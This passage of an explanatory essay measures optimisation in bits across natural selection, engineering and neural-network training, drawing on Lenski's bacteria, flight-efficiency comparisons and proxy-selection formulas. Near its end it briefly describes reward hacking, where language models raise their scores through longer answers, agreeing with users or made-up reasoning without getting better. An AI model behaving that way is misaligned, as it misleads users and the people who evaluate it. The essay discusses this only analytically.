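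A designer can also make several coordinated changes at once. Suppose an improvement needs four changes, each chosen from 1,000 options, and none of them helps without the others. There are 10^12 possible sets of changes, so identifying the right one takes about 40 bits, and selection cannot favour a partial set. A designer who has worked out how the parts fit together can put all four changes into the first prototype. If that prototype has an even chance of working, testing it provides 1 bit, and the designer's understanding has supplied the other 39.

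Models can also mislead designers, as the Wrights found with their 1901 glider. In the worst case, a designer's equations wrongly rule out the only design that works, so the designer never builds it, however many prototypes they try. Blind variation is slow, but it does not rule out a candidate because of a mistaken theory. Some systems combine the two approaches. In AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model proposes changes to programs and automatic tests select among them.

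### What comes back from a training step

People who train neural networks can log every trial, so training is the easiest of these processes to measure. The best-studied case is the language model, a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts the next token of a text and then receives the real one. The information it gains, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it had assigned to that token. If that probability was one in eight, the network gains 3 bits.

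In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates the average number of bits a network learns from each token it predicts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, the first predictions can yield up to about 16 bits each. The figure falls to about 11 bits once the network has learned how common each token is, and it is around 3 bits for most of training.

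Later, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces whole answers and a score determines which kinds of answer become more likely. In the outcome-only version, the score is a pass or a fail at the end, for example for a right or wrong solution to a mathematical problem. Each attempt, called an episode, yields at most 1 bit. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an episode of mathematical reasoning in 2025, and a million for long software tasks. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for mathematical reasoning and 0.000001 for long software tasks, or between 30,000 and 3 million times less than in pretraining.

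The same contrast holds for a single word. If a network assigns the right word a probability of one in 100,000, reading that word yields 16.6 bits, while guessing a word and learning only whether the guess was right yields an average of 0.0002 bits.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs in which a network had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. The results matched the theory, which predicts that a network shown the number needs only a few episodes however large N is, whereas one told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number of episodes proportional to N. The "1 bit per episode" figure is a best case. When N is 1,000, guessing with right-or-wrong feedback takes about 500 attempts to gain 10 bits, or 0.02 bits per attempt. If the feedback were "too high" or "too low", each guess could yield nearly a full bit, and about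 ten guesses would be enough.

### Gradients and random changes

A training step can change billions of values in a network yet carry little information. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why this is so for policy gradients, a common family of training methods. The update is a long list of numbers multiplied by a single number. The list gives the direction of change that would make the network's own answer more likely, and it depends only on the network and that answer. Only the single number, which measures how much better the answer did than expected, depends on the test. The update therefore cannot contain more information about the test than that number does.

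The limit doesn't necessarily apply to other methods. Thinking Machines mentions algorithms that also train the network to predict what it will observe, which might extract much more information from each episode. Partial credit can raise the limit too. Ord notes that a finely graded score could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a network could use more than a few of them.

A gradient lets one result guide a change in every parameter, whereas natural selection can act only on mutations that have already occurred. The gradient therefore makes good use of the available information about the target, but does not add to it.

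Evolution strategies are closer to natural selection. A programmer makes, say, 30 copies of a network, adds small random changes to all the values in each copy, and scores the copies on a task. The next network is the old one plus an average of the random changes, weighted by how well each copy did compared with the others. In effect, all 30 copies are parents of this one offspring, even the bad ones, because the average moves away from their changes.

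If the program uses only the order of the scores, 30 copies can yield at most log₂(30!), or 108 bits, which is 3.6 bits per copy. The size of the network doesn't change this limit, but it does affect the quality of the step. In a network with a billion values, the combined change from 30 copies is almost entirely unrelated to the task, with only about 0.0002 of its length along the direction of fastest improvement. Even so, researchers have used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with billions of values. This can work if most random directions do little harm and the useful change is small.

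| Method | What comes back | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, early | The correct token | about 16 per token |
| Next-token prediction, later | The correct token | about 3 per token on average |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | Pass or fail at the end | 1 per episode |
| Evolution strategy, 30 copies | The order of the scores | 3.6 per copy |

The units in the last column differ between rows, so the table does not rank the methods by the resources they need. For example, scoring one copy may require running it on hundreds of tasks, each thousands of tokens long.

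### Bits received, bits kept and bits that help

Reinforcement learning has worked much better than these counts would suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that hundreds or thousands of training steps can turn a model that barely manages a task into one that nearly always succeeds, and that large gains sometimes appear after ten. The essay explains that the few bits learned bear directly on the task. Most of what a network learns from predicting text has little to do with any given task. Ord makes a similar concession, giving the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board as an example of low-value information.

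As evidence, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* cites a comparison, on the same kind of data, between policy gradients and training a model to predict its own successful answers token by token. Predicting tokens supplies far more bits per answer than a pass-or-fail score, so it should do much better if the number of bits were what mattered. In practice it does worse. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because policy gradients also learn from failed answers, which the other method discards, but it still shows that bits per token are a poor guide to improvement.

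*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for how a model learns from scored answers. A model's answers vary in many ways that do not affect whether they are right. Over many answers, training repeatedly pushes features associated with success in the same direction, while its pushes on irrelevant features cancel out. A model that learns to copy a worked solution has no score to separate the useful steps from the incidental phrasing, so it has to learn both.

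If this is right, the useful change should fit into very little space. Both research groups tested this by freezing the original network and training a small number of added values. Thinking Machines used about 10,000 mathematical problems with 32 answers each, which could supply at most 320,000 bits. An add-on with 3 million values learned as well as the full network. This fits the theory but tests it only weakly, because 3 million values can hold far more than 320,000 bits.

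Morris and colleagues trained only 13 values, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training used 7,500 school mathematics problems, and the model gave four answers to each problem on each of three passes through the set. These 90,000 episodes supplied at most 90,000 bits, of which the trained values could hold no more than 208. The model then solved 91 per cent of the test problems, compared with 83 per cent when the same 13 values were trained on worked solutions instead.

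The size of the improvement is less certain than the final score. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76 per cent, but its results table lists that score for a smaller model and 88.2 per cent for this one, which would leave a gain of only a few points. A second experiment, with harder training problems, gives better evidence. The average score across six mathematics tests was 40.3 per cent before training, 50.1 with 13 trained values and 55.2 with all 7.6 billion. Training the 13 values, which hold 208 bits, therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain from training all of them.

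Even 208 bits may overstate what the model needed. The improbability measure depends on how many of the 2^208 possible settings would have done at least as well. If one in a thousand would, training achieved only about 10 bits. Morris and colleagues found that training a single value raised the score by about 4 percentage points. However, the 13 values acted through fixed directions calculated from the original network, so the 208 bits are meaningless without that network. The base models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would have left them less to learn.

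The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) separates the space needed during training from the space needed afterwards. Training a very small number of values directly often goes poorly because the reward is so sparse. The firm therefore trains a large teacher model without limiting the number of values, then has a small student learn from it token by token. The resulting change fits into a few kilobytes. Nobody could tell from those kilobytes alone how much search the teacher needed, just as a genome does not show how much selection produced it.

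Estimates for pretraining also depend on whether they count the information a model receives or the information it keeps. Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he assumes has about 10^12 values and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. At roughly 30 bits of storage per value, he gets 3 bits of capacity per token. But Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks could store only about 2 bits per value. At that rate GPT-4 could keep about 0.2 bits per token, and would have lost or never absorbed over 90 per cent of the information it received. The simulated population of Hledík and colleagues held an even smaller share of the information that selection could have supplied.

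The missing bits can still cause problems. If a model never passes a test, it receives no information, and policy gradients cannot start. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, reinforcement learning succeeds only when the required change is small compared with what the model already knows. Developers therefore often first train the model on examples that resemble the target task, so that at least some attempts succeed. Programs that learned video games from scratch needed an enormous amount of practice. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning builds deep skill on the trained tasks but little breadth, which would explain why it can succeed with so few bits.

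A language model in reinforcement learning is therefore like the engineer with two candidates left. Reinforcement learning looks very efficient because pretraining has already done most of the search. Pretraining in turn uses text in which people recorded what they had learned from their own trials. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example in recent years, and thinks that progress may have come mostly from wider and better data. If so, much of what looks like faster learning comes from giving models more of what people had already learned.

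### Removing parts from AI architectures

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, tried to compare designers with mutation directly by collecting 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or alter one part of a system and measure how its performance changes. Removing a whole component, as 568 of the experiments did, made performance worse in 68 per cent of cases, made little difference in 19 per cent and improved it in 13 per cent. In the organisms used for comparison, between 1 and 6 per cent of mutations were beneficial. For one animal virus, 69 per cent of mutations were harmful and 4 per cent were beneficial.

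Spiro concludes that the distribution has a similar shape in both cases, and that the larger beneficial share measures the advantage of directed search over blind search. A test that 13 per cent of candidates pass yields up to 0.56 bits of information, while one that 3 per cent pass yields up to 0.19. If the comparison held, designers would learn about three times as much from each pass-or-fail test, and would also find improvements more often.

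But removing a designed part is a poor equivalent of a random mutation. A typical mutation changes one letter of DNA and leaves the gene in place, so removing a part is more like disabling a whole gene. Spiro accepts this, and treats changes to a system's settings as the equivalent of small mutations. In the 213 experiments of this kind, the changes were harmful in 51 per cent of cases and neutral in 32 per cent, leaving 17 per cent beneficial. However, researchers chose which settings to change, so the changes were not random as mutations are.

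A more basic problem with reading 13 per cent as the success rate of directed search is that the figure is closer to an error rate for parts that designers decided to keep. When removing a component improves performance, the designers had included something harmful. Their success rate would be the share of new ideas that improved a system when first tried, which ablations of finished systems do not measure.

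The results also depend heavily on how the data were collected. None of the changes in the 140 experiments that Spiro selected by hand was beneficial. All the beneficial cases came from the 795 experiments that a language model extracted from papers, where the share was 15.3 per cent. Spiro attributes the difference to the fact that the hand-picked set contained only removals, while the other set included substitutions. Yet the 13 per cent is supposed to describe removals, so either removals do sometimes help or the automatic sorting put some substitutions in the wrong group. Publication biases the data in the opposite direction, because researchers usually publish ablations to show that their components are needed, and drop components that failed before they write the paper.

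The similar shapes are weak evidence of a common process. For most of the organisms, Spiro had to generate artificial samples from published summaries. Software engineers who make small deliberate changes to programs find a similar pattern, with many harmful effects and a few very large ones. Removing random parts from an airliner might well produce it too, as Spiro suggests, since almost any working machine with specialised parts is easier to damage than to improve.

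A better estimate of what designers learn per trial would need a laboratory's complete record of proposals, including those it abandoned after one bad run. The share that succeeded would give p, and the entropy formula would then give the most that designers could have learned from each pass-or-fail test. Publications rarely include such a record, but companies that log every training run may already have one.

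## Converting bits into rates, and what the rates leave out

Biologists usually state limits on selection per generation, while engineers plan in months and years. Dividing a biological limit by the length of a generation converts it to a rate over calendar time, but the result depends heavily on how fast a species breeds. The rate also leaves out how long a useful mutation takes to appear, whether improvements must come in a particular order, and whether they last.

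### From generations to years

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated at least 5 million years ago. Five million years is 250,000 generations of 20 years each. If each pair has four offspring, family size limits selection to 1 bit per generation, so selection could have added at most 250,000 bits to the human line in that time. That is 31 kilobytes, about as much plain text as a long magazine article.

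MacKay's square-root rule gives a very different total. Worden puts the information in the human genome at about 100 million bits, for which the rule would allow up to 10,000 bits per generation. At that pace, selection would fill the genome in 10,000 generations, or 200,000 years, and 25 times over in 5 million years. So 10,000 bits cannot be a long-run rate. At best it describes a burst of adaptation to new conditions. In MacKay's own formula, the gain shrinks towards zero as the last genes reach their correct state.

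It is easy to make mistakes when converting years into generations. In a passage on language, Worden equates 2 million years with 10,000 generations, which would make a human generation 200 years long. With 20-year generations, the correct figure is 100,000. Worden also counts 100 million generations in half a billion years of brain evolution, an average of one every five years. The last 2 million years of human evolution are therefore 0.4 per cent of that history in years but only 0.1 per cent in generations. The share in generations is the relevant one because the limit applies to each generation.

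A designer's rate is even more sensitive to what one counts. Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon designing a mechanism with a hundred parts, each with sixteen plausible versions. Choosing the one combination that works takes 400 bits of optimisation. At 1 bit per generation, a species with 20-year generations would need 8,000 years to gain as much. But the programmer learned most of what went into those choices before that afternoon, so dividing 400 bits by a few hours greatly overstates the rate.

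### How long a useful mutation takes

Selection also has to wait for something to select. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, uses two standard formulas to show how slow this can be. Take a population of N organisms and a new mutation whose carriers have 1 + s times as many offspring as the others:

probability of fixation = 2s

generations to fixation = 2·ln(N)/s

A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of fixation. If it succeeds in a population of 100,000, it takes about 768 generations to spread to every member. In a population five times as large, it takes only 107 generations more, because the time grows with the logarithm of population size. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage takes 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million, or 55,000 years for humans.

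The chance of success is low because a new mutation starts with a single carrier. If the number of offspring varies at random around an average of 1.03, that carrier has a 36 per cent chance of leaving none. Once the mutation has many carriers, its spread is nearly predictable. The mutation takes half of the 768 generations to reach half the population, and the rest to replace the old variants that remain.

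Both formulas assume a small, constant advantage and a large, well-mixed population of constant size. They also assume that no other helpful mutation is competing. And 2s applies only to helpful mutations, since drift alone can carry a mutation with no effect to fixation.

A mutation can take much longer to arise than to spread. With one copying error per 100 million letters, an error at a given letter occurs about once in 1,000 generations in a population of 100,000. If only 6 per cent of these mutations reach fixation, the average wait for one that does is nearly 17,000 generations. By Kimura's method, its fixation is worth 16.6 bits, so this letter gains about 0.001 bits per generation, including the wait. The population would need about a thousand such letters open to improvement at once to average 1 bit per generation.

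Improvements that depend on each other take longer still. Yudkowsky's example is a gene variant B that gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to organisms that also carry variant A. When 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 per cent. Once everyone has A, that chance rises to 10 per cent. The calculation assumes that recombination keeps separating A from B. If they sit close together on a chromosome, they can spread as a pair. A hundred such steps, at a thousand generations each, would take humans 2 million years, no matter how many unrelated improvements were spreading at the same time.

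### Bacteria as a test of bits per year

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks of glucose solution, and the experiment is still running. Researchers move 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask every day (Lenski 2017, *What is adaptation by natural selection?*). The cells multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.7 generations. They reproduce asexually, and all variation comes from new mutations.

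Each cell divides into two, and on average one of the two has lasting descendants, so the family-size argument allows 1 bit per generation. The table compares these bacteria with a human population of 10,000 adults in which each pair has four children. For the bacteria, it uses the figure of about 5 million cells passed on each day from *Mutations as Levy flights*. This implies about 75 million new cells per generation.

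| Limit in bits | Bacteria in one flask | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Per generation | 1 | 1 |
| Per year | 2,400 | 0.05 |
| Per trial | 0.00000001 | 0.00005 |

The bacteria's rate is nearly 50,000 times the other species' when measured per year, but almost 4,000 times lower per trial. These ratios mostly reflect how quickly bacteria divide and how many fit into a flask, and neither shows that one species is better at adapting than the other.

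The experiment also shows how far the populations fell short of the limit. According to Michigan State University, they reached 50,000 generations in February 2010, so the limit allowed each of them 50,000 bits. When researchers sequenced a cell from one population at generation 20,000, they found 45 mutations. If all 45 had reached fixation separately, each would count for about 22 bits by Kimura's method, for a total of about 1,000 bits, or 0.05 bits per generation.

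Even this total is probably too high. *Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model* notes that several mutations in this experiment became universal together, as passengers in one successful lineage, so selection did not act on each of them independently. However, *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment* (2016) compared 264 genomes and concluded that most of the mutations that became universal were beneficial, at least in populations that kept the original mutation rate.

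The fixation formula fits one measured case reasonably well. Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009), in *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, traced a mutation that raised fitness by about 5 per cent and spread between generations 500 and 1,500. For a population of 5 million cells, the formula predicts that this would take 617 generations. But the experiment measures fitness as a ratio of growth rates, so a 5 per cent advantage corresponds to only about 3.5 per cent per generation in the formula. This raises the prediction to about 890 generations. Both predictions fit within the observed thousand generations.

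A constant number of bits per year doesn't show how much the pace of improvement changed, because a 10 per cent improvement and a 0.1 per cent improvement both count as 22 bits. IFLScience's *The longest running evolution experiment has been going for 80000 generations* quotes Lenski describing a population whose fitness rose by about 30 per cent in the first 2,000 generations, in three steps of about 10 per cent each. A typical population had gained about 70 per cent after 50,000 generations. If the first population was typical, fitness rose about eighteen times as fast in the first 2,000 generations as in the next 48,000. Lenski attributes the slowdown to useful mutations helping less in bacteria that are already fit, and to competition between lineages with different useful mutations.

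### More trials are not the same as more steps

The solution in Lenski's flasks has always contained citrate, a second possible food that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on it after about 31,000 generations. None of the other eleven had done so by generation 66,000, although each had tested billions of mutations. Counting 1 bit per generation gives all twelve the same score at the point when one of them gained a new source of food.

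To grow efficiently on citrate, the bacteria needed a rearrangement of their DNA that put an existing gene under the control of a different switch, as well as certain other mutations. Lenski argues that the difficulty was not a shortage of mutations. A larger population would produce each of these changes more often, but the rearrangement would still not work well until the other mutations had occurred.

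The experiment also provides a rough test of how much extra mutations speed up adaptation. Half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and *Mutations as Levy flights* gives a hundredfold increase for one of them. Yet Lenski reports that fitness in these populations improved only slightly faster. The higher rates also produced more harmful mutations, and several of the populations later evolved lower rates again.

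Extra steps of selection can add more bits than extra trials within one step. One step with a trillion trials can supply at most 40 bits, and doubling the number of trials adds only one more. A hundred steps in which the better half breeds can supply up to 100 bits, even in a small population. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* makes this point about stars. Some stars last longer than others, but nobody should expect them to have complex internal parts that help them burn longer, because they go through only one step of selection.

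### Gains that do not last

Foxes and rabbits can both evolve to run faster without any change in how many rabbits the foxes catch. Selection adds bits to both species, but a biologist who ranks the foxes by hunting success finds no improvement because the rabbits, which are part of the foxes' environment, have also become faster.

Lenski describes a case from work on yeast by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams. Strain B displaced strain A, and strain C displaced strain B, but A could outcompete C. Natural selection drove each replacement, yet fitness relative to the ancestor, A, fell. Kimura's method would still give about 40 bits for the two replacements in a population of a million.

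Over long periods, gains and losses in complexity may roughly cancel. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argues that evolution has mostly replaced old complexity with new over the last 600 million years, and sees no reason to think that a dog is more complex than a dinosaur. If he is right, we can multiply a rate by 600 million years to estimate the total selection over that period, but not to estimate how much design remains.

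### What the rate is good for

Despite these problems, measuring in bits per generation or per year makes it possible to compare wings, enzymes and software in the same unit and to rule out some claims, which few other measures allow. For example, selection cannot have put a gigabyte of new design into the human genome since the split from chimpanzees, because the whole genome holds only about 700 megabytes.

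The method needs care in closer cases, such as Worden's argument against a theory by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues. They hold that human language appeared less than 200,000 years ago in a single, rapid event that introduced "merge", an operation that combines words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases without limit. Worden assumes a breeding population of about 10,000, or 2^13, and calculates the probability that one person would acquire a 24-bit innovation by chance as 2^13 × 2^−24, or about one in 2,000. He concludes that the theory fails.

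That conclusion does not follow from the numbers. Worden's threshold for dismissing an event is a chance of one in a billion, which this calculation reaches only at 43 bits. There are also 10,000 generations in 200,000 years, and if each gave the event a separate one-in-2,000 chance, it would probably have happened several times. The method would safely exclude an innovation that needed 60 bits at once, because its chance over all 10,000 generations is less than one in 10 billion. Nobody knows whether merge needed 10 bits or 60, so the dispute remains open.

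Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that the burden of correcting errors limits the flow of information from the environment into the genome, and that animals can overcome this limit by learning. The 31 kilobytes above therefore limit how much selection changed human DNA, but not what a human can learn and do in a lifetime.

Optimisation power may not be a single number. Natural selection improves digestion, resistance to disease, balance and hundreds of other things together, each by a little. Engineers usually improve a few specified qualities much more and hold the rest constant. Two processes could gain the same number of bits per year in these different ways, and a single rate would not distinguish them. Someone who needs a fast aircraft and someone who needs a machine that survives in a forest would be right to rank the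 two processes differently.

### Haldanes and the cost of an improvement

Biologists often measure how fast a trait changes in haldanes. One haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation in the trait's average. If the average weight of a species rises from 50 to 60 kg over 100 generations, and the standard deviation is 10 kg throughout, the rate is 0.01 haldanes. Worden's measure of information would show no gain here, because it measures how much the spread narrows. Narrowing without a change in the average would be a rate of zero haldanes.

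Selection alone cannot change a trait at a rate, in haldanes, greater than the standard deviation of relative fitness. When only the fitter half breeds, that standard deviation is 1, so the limit is one haldane. Selection of this kind on one fully inherited trait reaches 0.8 haldanes. Baez (2017) derives a related result in *Information Geometry (Part 16)*. When information is measured geometrically instead of in bits, the square of the rate at which a population learns is the variance of its fitness.

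Haldanes are easier to measure than bits because they require only two averages, a standard deviation and a number of generations. But a trait that rises by one standard deviation in ten generations and falls back in the next ten changes at 0.1 haldanes over the first ten generations and zero over all twenty. A high rate over a short period therefore cannot be extrapolated to a long one. The unit also has no obvious meaning for a single prototype, because there is no population from which to calculate a standard deviation.

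The resources used per unit of improvement can be measured for both organisms and machines. Lenski's experiment produced about 75 million new cells per generation, or 150 billion over 2,000 generations. Fitness rose by 30 percentage points in that time, so each point took 5 billion cells. At the later pace, each point took about 90 billion. This measure shows diminishing returns directly, unlike bits per generation.

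The time and money each trial takes also matter a great deal. Yudkowsky mocks the idea of a human planner who makes random changes and waits through 768 rounds of testing to adopt a 3 per cent improvement. A commenter replied that this might be worthwhile if each round required few enough resources. For a population of 100,000, 768 rounds amount to about 77 million trials. These would take about 21 hours if a computer could simulate each one in a millisecond, but would cost about 77 billion dollars if each required a 1,000-dollar physical prototype.

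### Animals and machines on the same task

Comparing how well evolved and engineered solutions perform does not require measuring bits. The research project AI Impacts proposed such a comparison in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), hoping that the pattern would help people judge how artificial minds will compare with evolved ones. It listed more than thirty tasks, from pumping blood to producing light, and asked how long engineers take to reach half of evolution's best performance, to match it and to double it. The comparisons it later published cover only flight.

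AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) scored two animals and ten machines by how far each flies per unit of energy, and by that distance multiplied by its mass. The table gives the central estimates for six of the twelve.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
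| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm, a model aeroplane | 0.12 | 32 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar aircraft | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The original comparison left out the Zephyr. The albatross beat the best machine on mass times distance by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7, and the butterfly beat every machine on distance by a factor of more than 10,000. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the result, summed it up as "Evolution mostly won." In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, which put the machines ahead by a factor of 50 on mass times distance and cut the butterfly's lead on distance to a factor of about 200.

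The Zephyr's score of 111.7 is hard to accept as a measure of efficiency. In level flight, mass times distance divided by energy equals the lift-to-drag ratio, multiplied by the share of the energy that pushes the aircraft forward, and divided by 9.8. For a 747, a ratio of about 17 and a share of about 35 per cent give 0.6, which agrees with the table. The Zephyr's score would require a ratio of about 1,100 even with perfect propulsion, and the best sailplanes reach about 70. The figure must leave out most of the energy that keeps the Zephyr in the air, or contain an error. AI Impacts states that it did not count the energy that flyers gain from sunlight or air currents.

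The albatross benefits from the same rule, because it takes much of its energy from the wind. An albatross that flapped all the way would score roughly 0.5, slightly less than the 747, given a lift-to-drag ratio of around 20 and muscles that turn about a quarter of their fuel into work. So whether animals or machines lead on this measure depends mainly on how one counts energy the flyer does not supply itself. On distance alone, the butterfly leads largely because it weighs about half a gram, while a jumbo jet carries hundreds of people. AI Impacts calls the comparison weak evidence, because the sample is small and none of the flyers was built or selected only for these measures.

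The same data partly answer the question about time. The Wright Flyer of 1903 scored a fifth as much as a monarch butterfly on mass times distance. The P-51 Mustang, which first flew in 1940, scored 0.38, more than the butterfly. From the Wright Flyer to the 747-400 of the late 1980s, the score rose about fifteenfold, doubling roughly every 22 years.

*How Much Worse are Human Engineered Artifacts than Evolution*, an undated set of rough calculations, covers other tasks. It concludes that machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their biological counterparts for the same performance, and that making them costs another 100 to 10,000 times as much.

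| Task | Machine compared with organism |
|---|---|
| Filtering blood (energy used) | About 1,000 times worse |
| Pumping blood (energy used) | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Detecting light (performance for a given power) | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Computing (operations per unit of energy) | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Capturing sunlight (efficiency) | Up to 10 times better |
| Capturing sunlight (time to repay the energy invested) | About 10,000 times worse |

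Many inputs are guesses. The author assumes that kidneys use energy in proportion to their share of body weight, which gives half a watt, compared with an average of 170 watts for a dialysis machine. For solar panels, the author converts the purchase price into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and admits that this may not be a coherent way to compare them with plants. The estimate that rice leaves are 50 times lighter than solar panels mistakenly spreads the weight of one standard panel over 10 square metres. A standard panel covers about 1.6 square metres, so the leaves are more like 300 times lighter.

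The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Kidneys and eyes are on the list because animals have them, and selection worked on them for hundreds of millions of years. A list of rockets, steel beams and radio links would make engineers look far better. The author also notes a bias in the other direction. Few people try to build an artificial organ when a hundredfold loss of efficiency would make it useless to patients, so the worst gaps may never appear in a table.

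In the historical cases the author examined, the gaps had often narrowed quickly. Solar panels were about 100 times more expensive in the 1960s, and a one-megapixel digital camera cost 10,000 dollars in 1991. The energy efficiency of processors had improved about tenfold every five years since 2000. The 2017 chip in the comparison was about 30 times less efficient than the brain, so at the same pace engineers would have caught up around 2025. That date could easily be five years too early or too late, because estimates of how much computing a brain does vary by a factor of ten or more.

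## How errors in evaluation waste selection

Selection acts on whatever the evaluation function measures. If the score is only weakly correlated with the target, some of the selection favours errors in the score instead of improvements in the target. The loss depends on how strong the correlation is, whether repeated tests would cancel the errors, and how score and target are related among the very highest scorers.

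### The gain formula

A selector may care about a target but score candidates on a proxy. If proxy and target scores jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation r, candidates that score z standard deviations above the mean on the proxy average r·z standard deviations above the mean on the target. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, candidates two standard deviations above the mean on the proxy average only one above the mean on the target.

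The selector looks at the proxy alone, so the same straight line applies to the candidates the selector keeps. Their average proxy score, again in standard deviations above the mean, is the selection intensity. It is 0.8 for the better half, 1.75 for the best tenth and 3.24 for the best one of 1,000. Putting it into the line gives

gain in target = selection intensity × correlation × spread of the target

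where the spread is the target's standard deviation.

Breeders know the same result as the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average in some trait, and heritability is the share of the trait's variance that comes from the additive effects of genes. The trait measured in the parent is the proxy, and the value of the genes it passes on is the target. Their correlation is the square root of the heritability. The standard deviation of the genetic values is that same square root times the standard deviation of the trait, so the expected gain in the offspring is the selection differential times the heritability. If the chosen sheep weigh 8 kg more than the flock average and the heritability is 0.25, their lambs should grow up about 2 kg heavier than average.

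Selection changes the average of a trait among the chosen parents by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, even if the trait doesn't follow a bell curve. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to recipes for training language models, and warns that a recipe can improve a proxy while making the model worse at its intended task.

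### The best of 1,000

Take a test with a correlation of 0.5 and use it to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, which is about 10 bits of selection. The winner averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy. On the target it averages

3.24 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.62 standard deviations

A perfect test reaches 1.62 with only about 12 candidates, or 3.6 bits.

The rest of the selection acted on noise in the score. A correlation of 0.5 arises when the score is the target plus independent noise with three times the target's variance. The score then has twice the target's standard deviation, so the winner scores 6.48 target standard deviations above average, of which 1.62 come from the target and 4.86 from noise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove more generally that, for a normally distributed target, each extra point of score corresponds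 to Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(noise)) points of target. This ratio is a quarter here and has the same form as heritability.

| Correlation | Gain from the best of 1,000 | Candidates a perfect test would need | Equivalent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.24 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | about 340 | 8.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | about 53 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | about 12 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | fewer than 4 | 1.9 |

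For very large numbers of candidates, selection intensity grows roughly as the square root of the number of bits, so multiplying the intensity by r has about the same effect as multiplying the bits by r². When the correlation r is 0.5, strong selection loses about three quarters of its bits.

Improving a test is often easier than adding enough candidates to make up for its errors. When the best of 1,000 candidates is selected, raising the correlation between test score and true quality from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the expected gain from 1.62 to 1.94 standard deviations. Reaching the same gain with the old test would take about 12,000 candidates, and matching the gain from a perfect test on 1,000 candidates would take more than ten billion.

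These are averages, and a single winner can be much worse. At a correlation of 0.5, the target values of candidates with the same score have a standard deviation of 0.87, so the top scorer of 1,000 has about a 3 per cent chance of being worse than the average candidate.

### Random noise and systematic error

Random noise varies between tests, so averaging repeated tests reduces it, but systematic error remains. In a wind tunnel, unsteady airflow might make readings vary, while walls too close to the model might raise the measured lift of every wide wing. Averaging in a second run would reduce the error from the airflow but not the error from the walls.

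Suppose a workshop can run 1,000 tests, and the tests' error variance is three times the target's variance. The workshop can test 1,000 candidates once each, or fewer candidates several times each. The table gives the gain in the target when all the error is random, and when half of the error variance is systematic.

| Candidates and tests for each | Gain, all error random | Gain, half systematic |
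|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, 1 test | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 250 candidates, 4 tests | 2.13 | 1.66 |
| 100 candidates, 10 tests | 2.20 | 1.54 |
| 20 candidates, 50 tests | 1.81 | 1.17 |

With purely random error, testing 100 candidates ten times each is worth a third more than testing 1,000 candidates once each. With the mixed error, testing each candidate ten times is worse than testing it once, because the repeats use up tests that could have gone to new candidates. No number of repeats can raise the correlation above 0.63 in that case.

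Systematic error is also harder to notice. Repeating the same test gives similar results, which makes the score look reliable, and only a different kind of test would reveal the error. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists longer answers, agreement with the user and made-up reasoning as behaviours that raise a language model's scores without improving its quality.

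### Genetic drift as a noisy test

Fitness can stand in for a target here, although natural selection has none. An organism's actual number of offspring is then a noisy measurement of its fitness, and genetic drift is the effect of that noise on the population.

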